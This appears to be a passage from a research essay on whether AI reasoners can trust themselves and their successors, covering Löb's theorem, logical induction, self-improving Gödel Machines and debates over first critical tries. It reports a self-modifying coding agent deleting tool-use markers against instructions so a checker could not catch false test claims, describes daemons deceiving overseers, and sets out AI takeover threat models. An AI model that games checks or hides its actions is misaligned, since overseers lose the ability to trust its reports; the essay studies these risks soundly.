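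To measure calibration, Arkoudas and Batzoglou had the models fill in missing steps in chains of equations and state their confidence in those steps. The researchers grouped the answers by stated confidence and compared each group's confidence with the share that was correct. Many of the models were poorly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Accepting only high-confidence answers is therefore not a reliable way to avoid errors.

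This result concerns single missing steps, not whole proofs. The models date from late 2024 onwards, so the newest ones may do better. The strongest models already did well on several of the easier tasks. On one proof-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%. But a model can become more accurate without getting better at recognising which of its answers are wrong.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that even the best models often write a proof containing a false step, then correctly reject the same step when they see it on its own. This resembles the car wash tasks, where models often had the relevant knowledge but did not use it. Having a model recheck every step separately should catch some of these errors with little extra effort, but it will miss any mistake that the model makes in both settings. In mathematics, a proof checker can catch those too, but a plan in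 the open world may have no check other than the model's own judgement.

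## Can a reasoner establish that its own reasoning is sound?

When a reasoner has no outside check on a plan, its confidence in the plan depends on how far it can trust its own reasoning. The formula from Ord and colleagues applies here too. If the reasoner concludes that a Mars landing has a 0.1% chance of failing, most of the real risk may come from the chance of an unnoticed mistake in its reasoning. To justify the 0.1% figure, it would have to use its own reasoning to show that this same reasoning very rarely goes wrong.

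When Zhu listed self-trust as a missing piece, he was thinking of hardware failures and software bugs. But even a reasoner free of both can't prove everything it would like to about itself.

### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Let T be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. Proofs in T are strings of symbols, which can be encoded as numbers, so T can express statements about its own proofs as statements about numbers. The notation □P means "P has a proof in T", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The claim that T is consistent is then ¬□⊥, meaning that ⊥ has no proof in T.

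Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, states that if T is consistent, it cannot prove ¬□⊥, the formula expressing T's consistency. This is less of a loss than it may seem, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency. Someone who doubted T would therefore learn nothing from such a proof, much as she would learn nothing from a stranger's assurance that he is honest.

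Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

A reasoner who trusts T would like to accept □P → P for every statement P, since this just means that whatever T proves is true. But Löb's theorem implies that T can prove □P → P only if it can prove P itself. For example, it seems harmless to accept that if T proves there are infinitely many twin primes, then there are infinitely many, even though nobody knows whether there are. Yet anyone who proved that conditional in T could also prove in T that there are infinitely many twin primes.

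Löb's proof needs three facts about T. First, if P has a proof, T can prove that it does, because checking a proof is only a calculation. Second, if both P → Q and P have proofs, so does Q, and T can prove this too. Third, T can prove that □P implies □□P. Gödel's methods also give a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P", or L ↔ (□L → P). The proof then goes as follows.

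1. Suppose □L. Since L amounts to □L → P, that conditional has a proof, and □L has one as well. Putting them together gives a proof of P. T can follow this reasoning, so T proves □L → □P.
2. We assumed that T proves □P → P. So T proves □L → P.
3. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
4. T can check that proof, so it proves □L. With step 2, it proves P.

Gödel's theorem is the case where P is ⊥. The statement □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement of consistency, so a proof of consistency would lead to a proof of a contradiction.

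A stronger system can prove that T is sound. We could add □P → P to T as an axiom for every P, but the new system can't prove its own soundness either. Real machines can search only for proofs of limited length, but that doesn't help, because Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

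### Handing over to a successor

These theorems are a problem for an agent that wants to hand its work to a better version of itself. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, studied how an agent could reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found it hard to write characters cleverer than he was. A chess player who could predict every move of a stronger program could play as well as the program, so a weaker player has to trust the program for more general reasons, such as how it chooses its moves.

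In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff modelled the problem using an agent that takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe. The agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T, but runs on a faster computer.

The agent knows that its successor will take an action b only after proving that b is safe, so it can prove □Safe(b) for any action b the successor takes. To approve the successor, though, it needs Safe(b), which requires □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only for actions that T already proves safe. If any action the successor might take is in fact unsafe, a sound T can't prove the implication for that action. The agent therefore has to reject a successor with exactly its own standards, even though that successor would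 never take the unsafe action. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

Two consistent formal systems can't solve the problem by proving each other sound, although one can prove the other sound. Suppose T proves that everything U proves is true, and U proves the same about T. Then for any statement P, U proves "if T proves P, then P". T proves this as well, because it proves that whatever U proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T then proves P. Since P could be any statement, T is inconsistent.

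The agent can, however, trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ do the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, but an agent that uses T₀ can't approve any successor. Each generation can prove less than the one before, even though it may have better hardware and search methods. An agent that starts with all of these systems can choose T₁₀₀ or T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ for its first successor, so it can allow as many handovers as it likes, but it has to choose a finite number in advance.

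An agent that accepts whatever a copy of itself has proved can put off a task forever, as a puzzle called the procrastination paradox shows. Suppose an agent has to make sure that a button gets pressed on some day, no matter which. Each morning it can press the button or leave the job to tomorrow's copy, and it prefers to leave it. Tomorrow's copy acts only if it has proved that the button will get pressed. If today's agent accepts such proofs without question, it concludes that the button will get pressed and leaves the job to tomorrow's copy. Every later copy does the same, so the button never gets pressed. This can't happen if each agent uses a weaker system than the one before, because the chain has to end and the last agent has no copy to leave the job to.

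Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical ways around the obstacle, but admitted that they had only partly dealt with the underlying puzzles. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar later built some of the machinery for this kind of reasoning in HOL, a logic that several proof assistants use. A reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) noted that the pair did not appear to have built a working proof checker inside HOL, which a program that updates itself would need. The reviewer considered the project high-risk and high-reward.

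All of this concerns agents that insist on proof. People hand work to others, and to their own future selves, without proving that every later decision will be right. An agent that reasons with probabilities might be able to do the same.

### Trust without proof

The logical inductor from the previous section, which sets its beliefs like prices in a market, does trust its future self. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for large n and any later day m that is not too hard to compute, its beliefs satisfy roughly

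Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) > p) ≥ p,

where Pₙ(φ) is the probability it gives to the statement φ on day n. For example, a reasoner may think there is a 40% chance that, after another year of thought, it will give a conjecture more than 90%. It must then give at least 36% now to the possibility that this happens and the conjecture is true.

A trader can profit if the reasoner breaks this rule. If the reasoner prices a share in the conjecture at only 70 cents today, on the condition that next year's price is above 90 cents, the trader can buy at 70 cents now and sell for more than 90 next year. A reasoner that kept undervaluing its later opinions would lose money without limit.

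This avoids Löb's theorem because the reasoner never has to accept that its future self is certainly right, only that it is right about as often as its probabilities suggest. A self-referential statement that would produce a contradiction in logic instead gets an intermediate price. Take the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". Traders buy if the price is well below 50 cents, because the statement is then true, and sell if it is well above, because the statement is then false. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's prices for an endless series of such statements, one for each day, approach 50 cents.

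They also proved that the reasoner comes to believe that T's proofs contain no contradiction, up to any length a computer program can specify, such as a trillion trillion lines on the nth day. The reasoner can't prove that T is consistent, but it can become very confident that nobody will run into a contradiction.

In *My take on agent foundations* (2018), written before his post on zero-shot reasoning, Zhu argued that the logical induction criterion captures exactly what it takes to avoid getting stuck forever in an "epistemic pit". Any error that lasted forever would be a pattern that some trader could exploit forever. But the criterion permits a pit that lasts a billion days. The self-trust theorem also holds only in the long run, and until then a reasoner may trust a later self that is just as badly wrong. The theorem covers only beliefs, and only those of the same reasoner after more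 thought. It doesn't establish whether an agent should hand control to a successor with a different design.

### When would an agent rewrite itself?

Abram Demski, who studies the theory of agents, has worked on that question for several years. His *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) describes the "tiling problem" as working out when one agent will choose to modify another, usually a later version of itself. His approach draws on updateless decision theory, which Dai originated.

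An example shows why updatelessness might help. Somebody who is very good at predicting the agent tosses a coin. On heads, she asks it for $100. On tails, she gives it $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An ordinary agent that sees heads gains nothing by paying, so it refuses. If it thinks ahead, it will want to rewrite itself before the toss so that it would pay. An updateless agent uses its initial beliefs to choose a response to every possible observation, and sticks to those choices. It would pay anyway, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

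Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport turned this idea into a theorem in their paper *Understanding Trust*. As *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) states it, an updateless agent never expects a self-modifying action to do better than its best ordinary action:

E(u | the best self-modifying action) ≤ E(u | the best ordinary action),

where u measures how well things turn out. The theorem assumes that the agent's initial beliefs are coherent and that it is logically omniscient, so that it knows at once everything that follows from what it knows. That is a very large assumption in this context. An agent that already knows every logical consequence can't gain from a successor that thinks faster, so the theorem leaves out the main reason for wanting one.

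*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to remove the assumption. It lets the agent make errors when it estimates how good its options are, and argues that these errors add to the final result without compounding. If the agent learns over many rounds, its average error shrinks towards zero. The argument still needs some further condition, such as that the agent's choice in one situation gives no evidence about its choice in another.

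To see why, suppose action A is worth 0.9 if the agent chooses well in some other situation and 0.2 if it chooses badly, while action B is worth 0.8 or 0.1 in the same two cases. A is better in either case. But if the agent believes that it takes A only when it chooses badly in the other situation, and B only when it chooses well, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, and takes B.

The draft's alternative to this condition is to make the agent explore its options. That may be fine for an agent with many rounds ahead of it, but an agent landing on Mars gets no benefit from a small average error over later rounds. The agents that Cohen and colleagues studied also destroyed themselves by exploring.

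Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) describes another improvement. *Understanding Trust* treated self-modification as a special kind of action that always works as intended. Its successor, *Communication & Trust*, gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. Demski calls this change incremental, but it brings the theory closer to real machines, which can damage themselves by accident.

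According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at the research training programme MATS, Demski currently wants to model human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and progress in AI as another, then ask when the first should trust the second. The self-trust theorem doesn't answer this question because it relies on both sets of beliefs coming from the same market.

### The reasoner as a physical object

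Most of these theories treat a reasoner as a program that always runs correctly. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, survey what goes wrong when the reasoner is part of the world it is thinking about. For instance, it has to fit its model of the world within itself and reason about itself as another physical thing.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, give an example of how a physical machine can differ from its description. Researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. The search would not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant. A reasoner that checks a description of its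 own circuits could also miss physical effects that the description leaves out.

Solomonoff induction doesn't help with this, because it treats the reasoner as separate from its environment, connected only by a stream of observations. Soares and Fallenstein pose the problem of replacing it with a theory for reasoners inside the world, but they don't settle even how to define the set of possible worlds.

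A reasoner can look for its own faults by testing itself as it would any other machine. It can repeat a calculation on different hardware, or try problems with known answers. Löb's theorem does not rule out such evidence, but the evidence has the usual limits of testing, especially when the new problem is unlike the old ones.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California applied Gödel's argument to AI systems that people rely on. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider a system that receives a problem and either answers it or replies "don't know". They define three properties:

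- The system is accurate if it never gives a false answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trusts the system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate, whether because of a proof, a good record or a mistake.
- The system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three.

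The main example is a system, A, that must decide whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it always stops. Suppose for now that A itself always finishes. A program G runs A on G's own code. If A outputs "well-behaved", G goes into an infinite loop. If A outputs anything else, G stops at once.

If A answered "well-behaved", G would loop and the answer would be false. An accurate system therefore never gives that answer, so G always stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this argument as a short proof that G is well-behaved, but A can never report that conclusion without making it false.

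A could follow every step of the argument except the premise that A is accurate. If it adopted that premise and acted on it, it would be wrong about G. This is Löb's theorem in another form. A human can safely use the premise because G doesn't depend on her answer. A second AI system that trusted A could also give the right answer about G, although there would be a similar program that caused the same trouble for that system.

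Panigrahy and Sharan's full proof doesn't assume that A finishes. In this version, G receives a program P and a supposed record of A's work on P. If the record is genuine and ends with "well-behaved", G runs P on the same inputs and returns the result with "Not" in front of it. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is accurate, G runs only programs that stop, so G stops too. If A ever called G well-behaved, G could be given its own code and the record of that verdict. It would then have to return its own output with "Not" in front of it, which is impossible.

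The result also holds for tasks with a time limit. Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program with a short proof that it won't stop within, say, a trillion steps, but A must answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost a trillion steps itself. They extend the argument to planning, finding a route through a network, and checking whether a program ever does something harmful.

### Does it matter if the system can make mistakes?

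Few people expect an AI system never to be wrong, so Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that are only calibrated. Let p be the chance that A, which may now use random numbers, answers "halts" when asked about a program. They call A calibrated if the program's real chance of halting is within 25 percentage points of p whenever p is above zero, and if the same holds for the answer "does not halt".

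The new program runs A on the program's own code repeatedly until it has determined, with at most a 1% chance of error, whether p is above or below a half. It then loops forever if p is above a half and stops if p is below.

| How often A answers "halts" | Chance that the program halts | Is A calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| More than half the time | At most 1% | No, p is far too high |
| Exactly half the time | At most 10%, because the sampling almost never ends | No, p is too high by at least 40 points |
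| Less than half the time, but sometimes | At least 99% | No, p is far too low |
| Never | At least 99% | It can be, but it never gives the right answer |

A logical inductor copes with paradoxical statements by keeping its price so close to the threshold that nobody can exploit the difference. That doesn't work in the second row, because a program that can't determine which side of the threshold p is on runs forever.

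This is still a much stronger requirement than calibration in the usual sense, which is judged over many claims together. Panigrahy and Sharan require A to be roughly right about each program separately. A reasoner that confidently misjudged this one program but was right about a million others would be very well calibrated by Zhu's standard.

The original theorem similarly depends on zero error, because people have an advantage over A only if they trust it completely. If they believe that A is wrong about one program in a million, they can't prove that G stops, since G is the sort of program that A might get wrong.

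G is also a contrived program. It contains or calls A and does the opposite of what A predicts, which software for a Mars lander would not need to do. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that A could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They reply, correctly, that programs that call general-purpose AI systems may not be so unusual once those systems are in wide use, but most such programs won't be designed to contradict the answer. An attacker could write one that misbehaves only if the checker approves it, but the checker can answer "don't know", and a cautious operator will then refuse to run the program. The operator will also reject a few harmless programs this way, which seems a small loss.

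Building a better system that can handle G doesn't remove the limit, because the new system has its own version of G. This rules out a single system that can check everything, including all software that uses it, but it hardly affects someone who wants a reliable check on a particular rocket.

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose drew a much bolder conclusion from Gödel's work. They argued that human minds can't be machines, because humans can see the truth of statements that a given machine can't prove. A standard objection is that humans can't be certain their own reasoning is sound, and without that certainty they can't see that these statements are true. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid the objection by making trust an explicit assumption about the AI system. They don't claim that humans reason better than machines in general, and their argument would work just as well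 if A were a human and someone else wrote the proof.

### The five-and-ten problem

A reasoner could use a perfectly sound system and still choose badly. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss, an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, which is this:

1. Search for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y".
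2. If the search finds one in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If S has a proof that the search can find, the agent will take the $5. It will get $5, so the first half of S is true. It won't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half is true too. So if S has a proof, S is true. T can prove this from the agent's program, and by Löb's theorem T therefore proves S. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

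Every step in the agent's reasoning is valid, so a proof checker would accept all of it. This is the problem of logical counterfactuals from Zhu's list, since the second half of S is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10.

The same kind of self-fulfilling proof can also be useful. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there is a proof that both will cooperate, both find it and cooperate. It follows by Löb's theorem that such a proof exists, so both cooperate. Critch showed that this works even when the programs can search only for proofs of limited length. Whether Löb's theorem helps or harms an agent therefore depends on which statement its program makes self-fulfilling.

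One proposed repair, known as the chicken rule, has the agent first look for a proof that it won't take some action, and take that action at once if it finds one. If the agent's system is sound, the search can never succeed, because success would make the proved statement false. The agent then can't rule out in advance that it will take the $10. However, the rule only protects against proofs that the search can reach. It could also be dangerous in an agent with a false axiom. For example, if the axiom let a spacecraft "prove" that it would never vent its fuel, the rule would make it vent the fuel immediately.

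Probabilities don't solve the problem on their own either. An agent that has never taken the $10 may keep believing it is worthless, because it never sees evidence otherwise. It can find out by occasionally choosing at random, but not when a wrong choice would be fatal. The result of a random choice may also differ from the result of a deliberate one, especially if other people are trying to predict the agent.

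Engineers usually avoid all this by treating a decision as an input that they can set to any value. To compare two landing sites, they put each one into the equations and calculate the result. That works because nothing else in the equations depends on how they decide. It works less well for Zhu's task of making a trillion dollars. If several firms run the same trading program, it makes no sense for one copy to calculate what would happen if it sold while the others held, because they all make the same decision. It has to calculate what would happen if the program as a whole gave a different answer. But it is mathematically impossible for a deterministic program with fixed inputs to give a different answer, and there is no generally accepted way to work out what would follow if it did.

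## Is a formal account needed, or is correcting errors along the way enough?

None of the theories described so far can guarantee that a real plan will work on the first attempt. People usually manage without one because they notice their mistakes and correct them. Zhu thinks relying on correction will stop being safe when AI systems design their own successors.

### Errors over many successors

In recursive self-improvement, each version of an AI system makes a better one. Zhu is describing a fast process that takes less than a year and ends with nearly the best possible algorithms for intelligence. He expects somebody to start it eventually, because people have strong incentives to build more powerful AI and keeping humans involved would slow development down.

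Anyone designing a successor far more powerful than herself would want to know that it shares her goals. Zhu argues that thinking hard and finding no problem isn't enough, particularly when the successor will make its own successors, whose values might drift. A small bug might also leave a security hole that goes unnoticed until a "daemon" (a process inside the AI system that pursues its own goals) exploits it.

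Suppose each handover has a probability p of introducing a disastrous error that nobody corrects. The chance that n handovers all go well is (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 1,000, a chain of 1,000 handovers goes well only 37% of the time. For a chain of a million to go well 99% of the time, p has to be about one in 100 million, and testers would need about 300 million clean handovers to demonstrate that.

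But the risk may not stay constant. If it starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the total stays below 2% however long the chain is. The risk could fall like this if the early systems have the right goals and use their growing abilities to avoid errors. Zhu suspects that a superintelligence would want to become a good zero-shot reasoner. He would be happy if a well-intentioned AI system became one before making a serious mistake, but he doesn't trust that this will happen. If he is right about what such systems would want, most of the danger lies in the first few handovers, when the reasoners are least capable.

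### Zhu's probabilities

Zhu thinks there is about a 20% chance that people need to formalise zero-shot reasoning before they can build AI that enables a "pivotal act", a decisive step that protects the world from dangerous AI. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that they need to formalise it before they can build a self-improving AI that they know to be safe. An AI could be safe without anyone knowing it, so the 85% figure is not the chance of disaster without a formal account.

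He lists three conditions under which work on the problem today would most likely turn out to be unhelpful:

- AI advances slowly once it reaches roughly human level (about 20%).
- Humanity agrees not to build a self-improving AI and keeps to this for a billion years (about 10%).
- People safely hand most of the formalising to powerful AI systems or simulated human brains, and use the result before somebody else builds a dangerous self-improving AI (about 50%).

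If these are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them holds. Even if they aren't, the chance is at least 50%, so by Zhu's own numbers the work is at least as likely as not to be unnecessary. He still considers it one of the best ways to reduce the risk of human extinction. The two views are consistent, because insurance can be worth buying even if the owner will probably never claim on it. The numbers are Zhu's personal guesses.

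Zhu also describes a way to do without a formal account, in which AI systems might learn to accept correction from people, become more willing to accept it as they grow more powerful, and be easy to protect from daemons. He thinks it unlikely that all of this is true, and suspects that people might need a formal account to find out whether it is.

It is less clear how the formal account would make a system safe. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) separate several arguments for MIRI's theoretical work. One is that a precise theory of rational agency would let people build at least one advanced AI system from the ground up and understand how it reasons. A more ambitious one is that the theory would let them predict what any AI system will do, including one they trained without understanding it. Zhu's argument needs only the first, but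 then somebody has to build the self-improving AI from the theory. If people train a neural network instead, they won't be able to tell from a definition of sound reasoning whether the network meets it.

The least demanding argument Rice and Manheim describe for treating this work as essential is that it would make people less confused about what they are trying to build. Its supporters compare aligning AI without such understanding to flying to the Moon without having invented calculus.

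### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed Zhu's argument in the comments on the 2018 post. He thought Zhu was picturing an AI system that maximises an explicit measure of value, and that a faulty change could easily replace that measure with a different one. He expected that in practice a bad change would usually make a system perform worse without making it dangerous. OpenAI trained bots to play the video game *Dota 2* with a bug that penalised them for reaching level 25, and they still learned to play well. A competent AI system could notice that a change had made it worse and undo it, or try the change on a copy of itself first.

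Vaniver, another commenter, asked whether this would work for changes to the part of a system that makes or evaluates changes. He mentioned Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that rewrote its own rules. It sometimes damaged itself so badly that it stopped working, and its programmer had to notice and restart it.

Vaniver thought that reasoning correctly about self-modification might require a complicated theory, and that a capable system might not realise it needed one. For example, it might change both its behaviour and its idea of what counts as a mistake, so that the new version would find nothing to fix. A system might also accept many changes that each seem worth a small risk, although the combined risk is disastrous. Zhu shared this worry about sufficiently complex changes. Shah replied that they were imagining a system much less sensible than a person. He thought he could improve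 a human being safely if he understood the tools and could test the changes first.

Shah and Vaniver are partly talking about different errors. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of introducing a dangerous error that tests can find, and the tests miss one such error in 1,000. Each change also has a 0.01% chance of damaging the tests themselves. Over 1,000 changes, the chance of at least one uncorrected error is about 10%. If undamaged tests caught every such error, the chance would still be about 9.5%, because most of the risk comes from damage to the tests. Shah is right that testing can deal with most errors, but his approach also needs some way to protect the tests.

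Shah also replied that people can keep correcting course. Zhu had talked about an AI that competently pursues human values for a billion years. Shah advised against building one and suggested instead building AI that helps people with whatever they are trying to do and keeps learning from them. If even a one in a million chance of a critical error was too high over a billion years, people could spend some of the first 10,000 years working out how to reduce it.

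Zhu didn't think they would have 10,000 years. He imagined the equivalent of millions of years of human thought happening within hours. Shah put the chance of this at about 0% for the first AI with general human-level abilities, and expected people to have very capable AI helpers by the time anything similar became possible. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how fast AI would improve, which a theory of reasoning can't settle.

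### Would a formal guarantee stop daemons?

Zhu said he worried mainly about daemons, and less about values changing at random. Shah doubted that formalising zero-shot reasoning would help with daemons. He pointed out that Solomonoff induction has strong mathematical guarantees, yet it is where researchers are most confident that daemons arise. Some of the programs it uses as hypotheses might simulate intelligent beings. Those beings could predict our observations accurately for a long time to gain influence, then give a false prediction when doing so benefits them.

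The guarantee limits only the total error, so a daemon could stay within the limit and still be wrong on the one occasion that matters. This requires the daemon's program to have enough weight compared with the true hypothesis, and nobody knows whether any such program does.

Zhu replied that he regarded Solomonoff induction as an unattainable ideal of rationality, not a formal account of zero-shot reasoning. The daemons he had in mind would arise inside a physical AI system, which he compared to a society full of competing factions. He hoped the system could reason about the security of its own code well enough to make that code almost impossible to exploit. Shah compared this to using a bazooka to kill a fly, and suggested studying daemons directly. Zhu agreed that daemons needed their own research, and claimed only that zero-shot reasoning might be critical for stopping some of them.

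Proofs remove some of the security holes that a daemon could use, as they did in the seL4 kernel. But a daemon may still be able to do harm in ways that a theorem about average error, or about a program's memory, doesn't rule out.

### Self-improvement by proof

Two designs for self-improving programs show what each approach gains and loses. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with axioms describing its hardware, its own code, whatever it knows about its environment, and a measure of success called utility. It then searches through possible rewrites and proofs until it proves a statement of this form:

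E(utility, if I make this rewrite now) > E(utility, if I leave my code as it is).

Here E is the expected value. Once the program has the proof, it makes the rewrite, which may replace even the part that searches for proofs.

The right-hand side includes the value of continuing to search. Suppose the program has found a rewrite that would make it 5% faster, but installing it would prevent a 50% improvement that the program is likely to find tomorrow. The program can't prove that it should make the first rewrite now, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite it makes is globally optimal, given its axioms, its resources and the way it began searching.

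The program has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, either because no proof exists or because finding one would take too long. The Löbian obstacle makes this worse when a successor relies on proofs of its own. The axioms about the environment could also be wrong, like any other world model. Schmidhuber was not worried about the limits of proof, because if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people often try out improvements and adopt them without proof.

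### Self-improvement by trial

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced the proofs with tests. They argue that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, a new tool for testing code might improve a program, or it might confuse the program if it usually uses a different tool.

The system starts with a single coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have had few descendants. The agent examines records of its own performance, suggests a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. It discards any agent that has lost the ability to edit code and adds the rest to the archive, including mediocre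 ones, because a later improvement might build on them.

After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs and a step in which they reviewed one another's work. Versions of the system without self-improvement or without the archive did worse. This fits Shah's view well, since a bad change usually results in only one failed copy.

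In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run software tests. A checking program looked for markers that showed when an agent had used a tool. One agent got a high score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the program could no longer detect false claims. The researchers would have counted this as a success if they had looked only at the score, but they found out what had happened because they kept a record of every change.

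The benchmark had problems too. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a selection checked by people to remove unsolvable tasks, but they noted that language models had probably seen SWE-bench during training. OpenAI, which had published the selection, reported in 2026 that leading models had seen some of the problems, and that many of the problems the models kept failing had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. These flaws make it harder to know how much of the 30-point gain reflects better programming in general, though they don't explain away the improvement, because the underlying language model stayed the same throughout.

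Zhang and colleagues also assumed that an agent that scores better on programming tasks will be better at improving itself. Wang and colleagues questioned this assumption in a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. That measure is closer to Zhu's concern, since an agent can perform well and still produce bad successors.

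People kept some control over the Darwin Gödel Machine by running its agents in an isolated environment and not letting them retrain the language model or change how the system chose agents from the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), some other systems also let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This gives them more ways to improve, but a mistake in that procedure can affect every later change, as it could in Eurisko.

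### When is there a first critical try?

Testing is less reassuring if a single failure would be final. In 2024, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, pointed out that any action is a critical try if it relies on an assumption that would be disastrous if false. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the water might be poisoned and the drinker couldn't learn from her mistake. Nobody worries about this, because poison is so unlikely. A first critical try is therefore alarming only if there is a reasonable chance of failure.

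People can also prepare for it by learning from smaller failures, for example by catching an AI system that tries and fails to seize power. As with Apollo, this works if the smaller attempts resemble the critical one closely enough. Carlsmith thinks the main fear about AI is that they won't resemble it, perhaps because the AI systems will be trying to defeat the tests.

He places the first critical try at the point where AI systems could permanently disempower humanity if they tried. After that, people's safety depends on what the systems choose to do, and no longer on what they are able to do. He distinguishes four ways to reach that point:

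| Who could take over | How people might avoid this |
|---|---|
| A single AI agent | Keep power widely spread and defences strong, so that no one agent could win |
| A group of agents working together | Depend less on AI agents to restrain one another, and stop them from coordinating |
| Many agents seeking power at around the same time, without coordinating | The hardest to avoid, because preventing coordination doesn't help |
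| Many agents doing so over a longer period | Notice each case and correct it before the next |

Carlsmith thinks it is plausible that no single agent will ever be able to take over, and that this is worth working towards. The second and third situations are harder to avoid, because people may need powerful AI agents to guard against other powerful AI agents. There may also be no clear moment when the critical try begins, because each system in a series might have a slightly better chance of succeeding than the one before.

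### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky restated the more pessimistic view in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI). He argues that a project can still have only one chance even if its designers have built in a way to correct mistakes. NASA's Viking 1 lander could receive software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive a fix, and NASA never regained contact.

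His second example is Mars Observer, a probe that lost contact with Earth three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had experience with earlier probes, but tests on Earth could not reproduce 11 months of weightlessness.

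Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker AI systems, but not that they can learn enough. Every experiment they survive involves AI that was unable or unwilling to kill everyone, and a system that could do so may behave differently. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars reveals little about whether to trust him with a billion, partly because he can work out when stealing is worthwhile. Yudkowsky adds that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probes.

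Yudkowsky's examples show that such failures happen, but not how often. Viking 1 was also NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and it landed safely and worked for six years, though NASA had planned for only 90 days. His third example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940. A commenter on the essay points out that Germany had only one chance too, and its plan worked.

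Yudkowsky writes that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe, even in principle, and that MIRI knew this from the start. He concludes that nobody should try to build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Zhu wasn't seeking certainty either, but he was more hopeful that a formal account could justify high confidence.

### How much can people learn beforehand?

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher who had criticised Yudkowsky's earlier writing on the subject, replied that each new level of AI capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. He thinks work done with weaker systems can change this chance substantially. He and Yudkowsky agree that critical tries exist but disagree about how much preparation can achieve. Marks found no reason in the essay to change his estimate. Historical examples can't provide one, because they don't show how closely future AI systems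 will resemble present ones.

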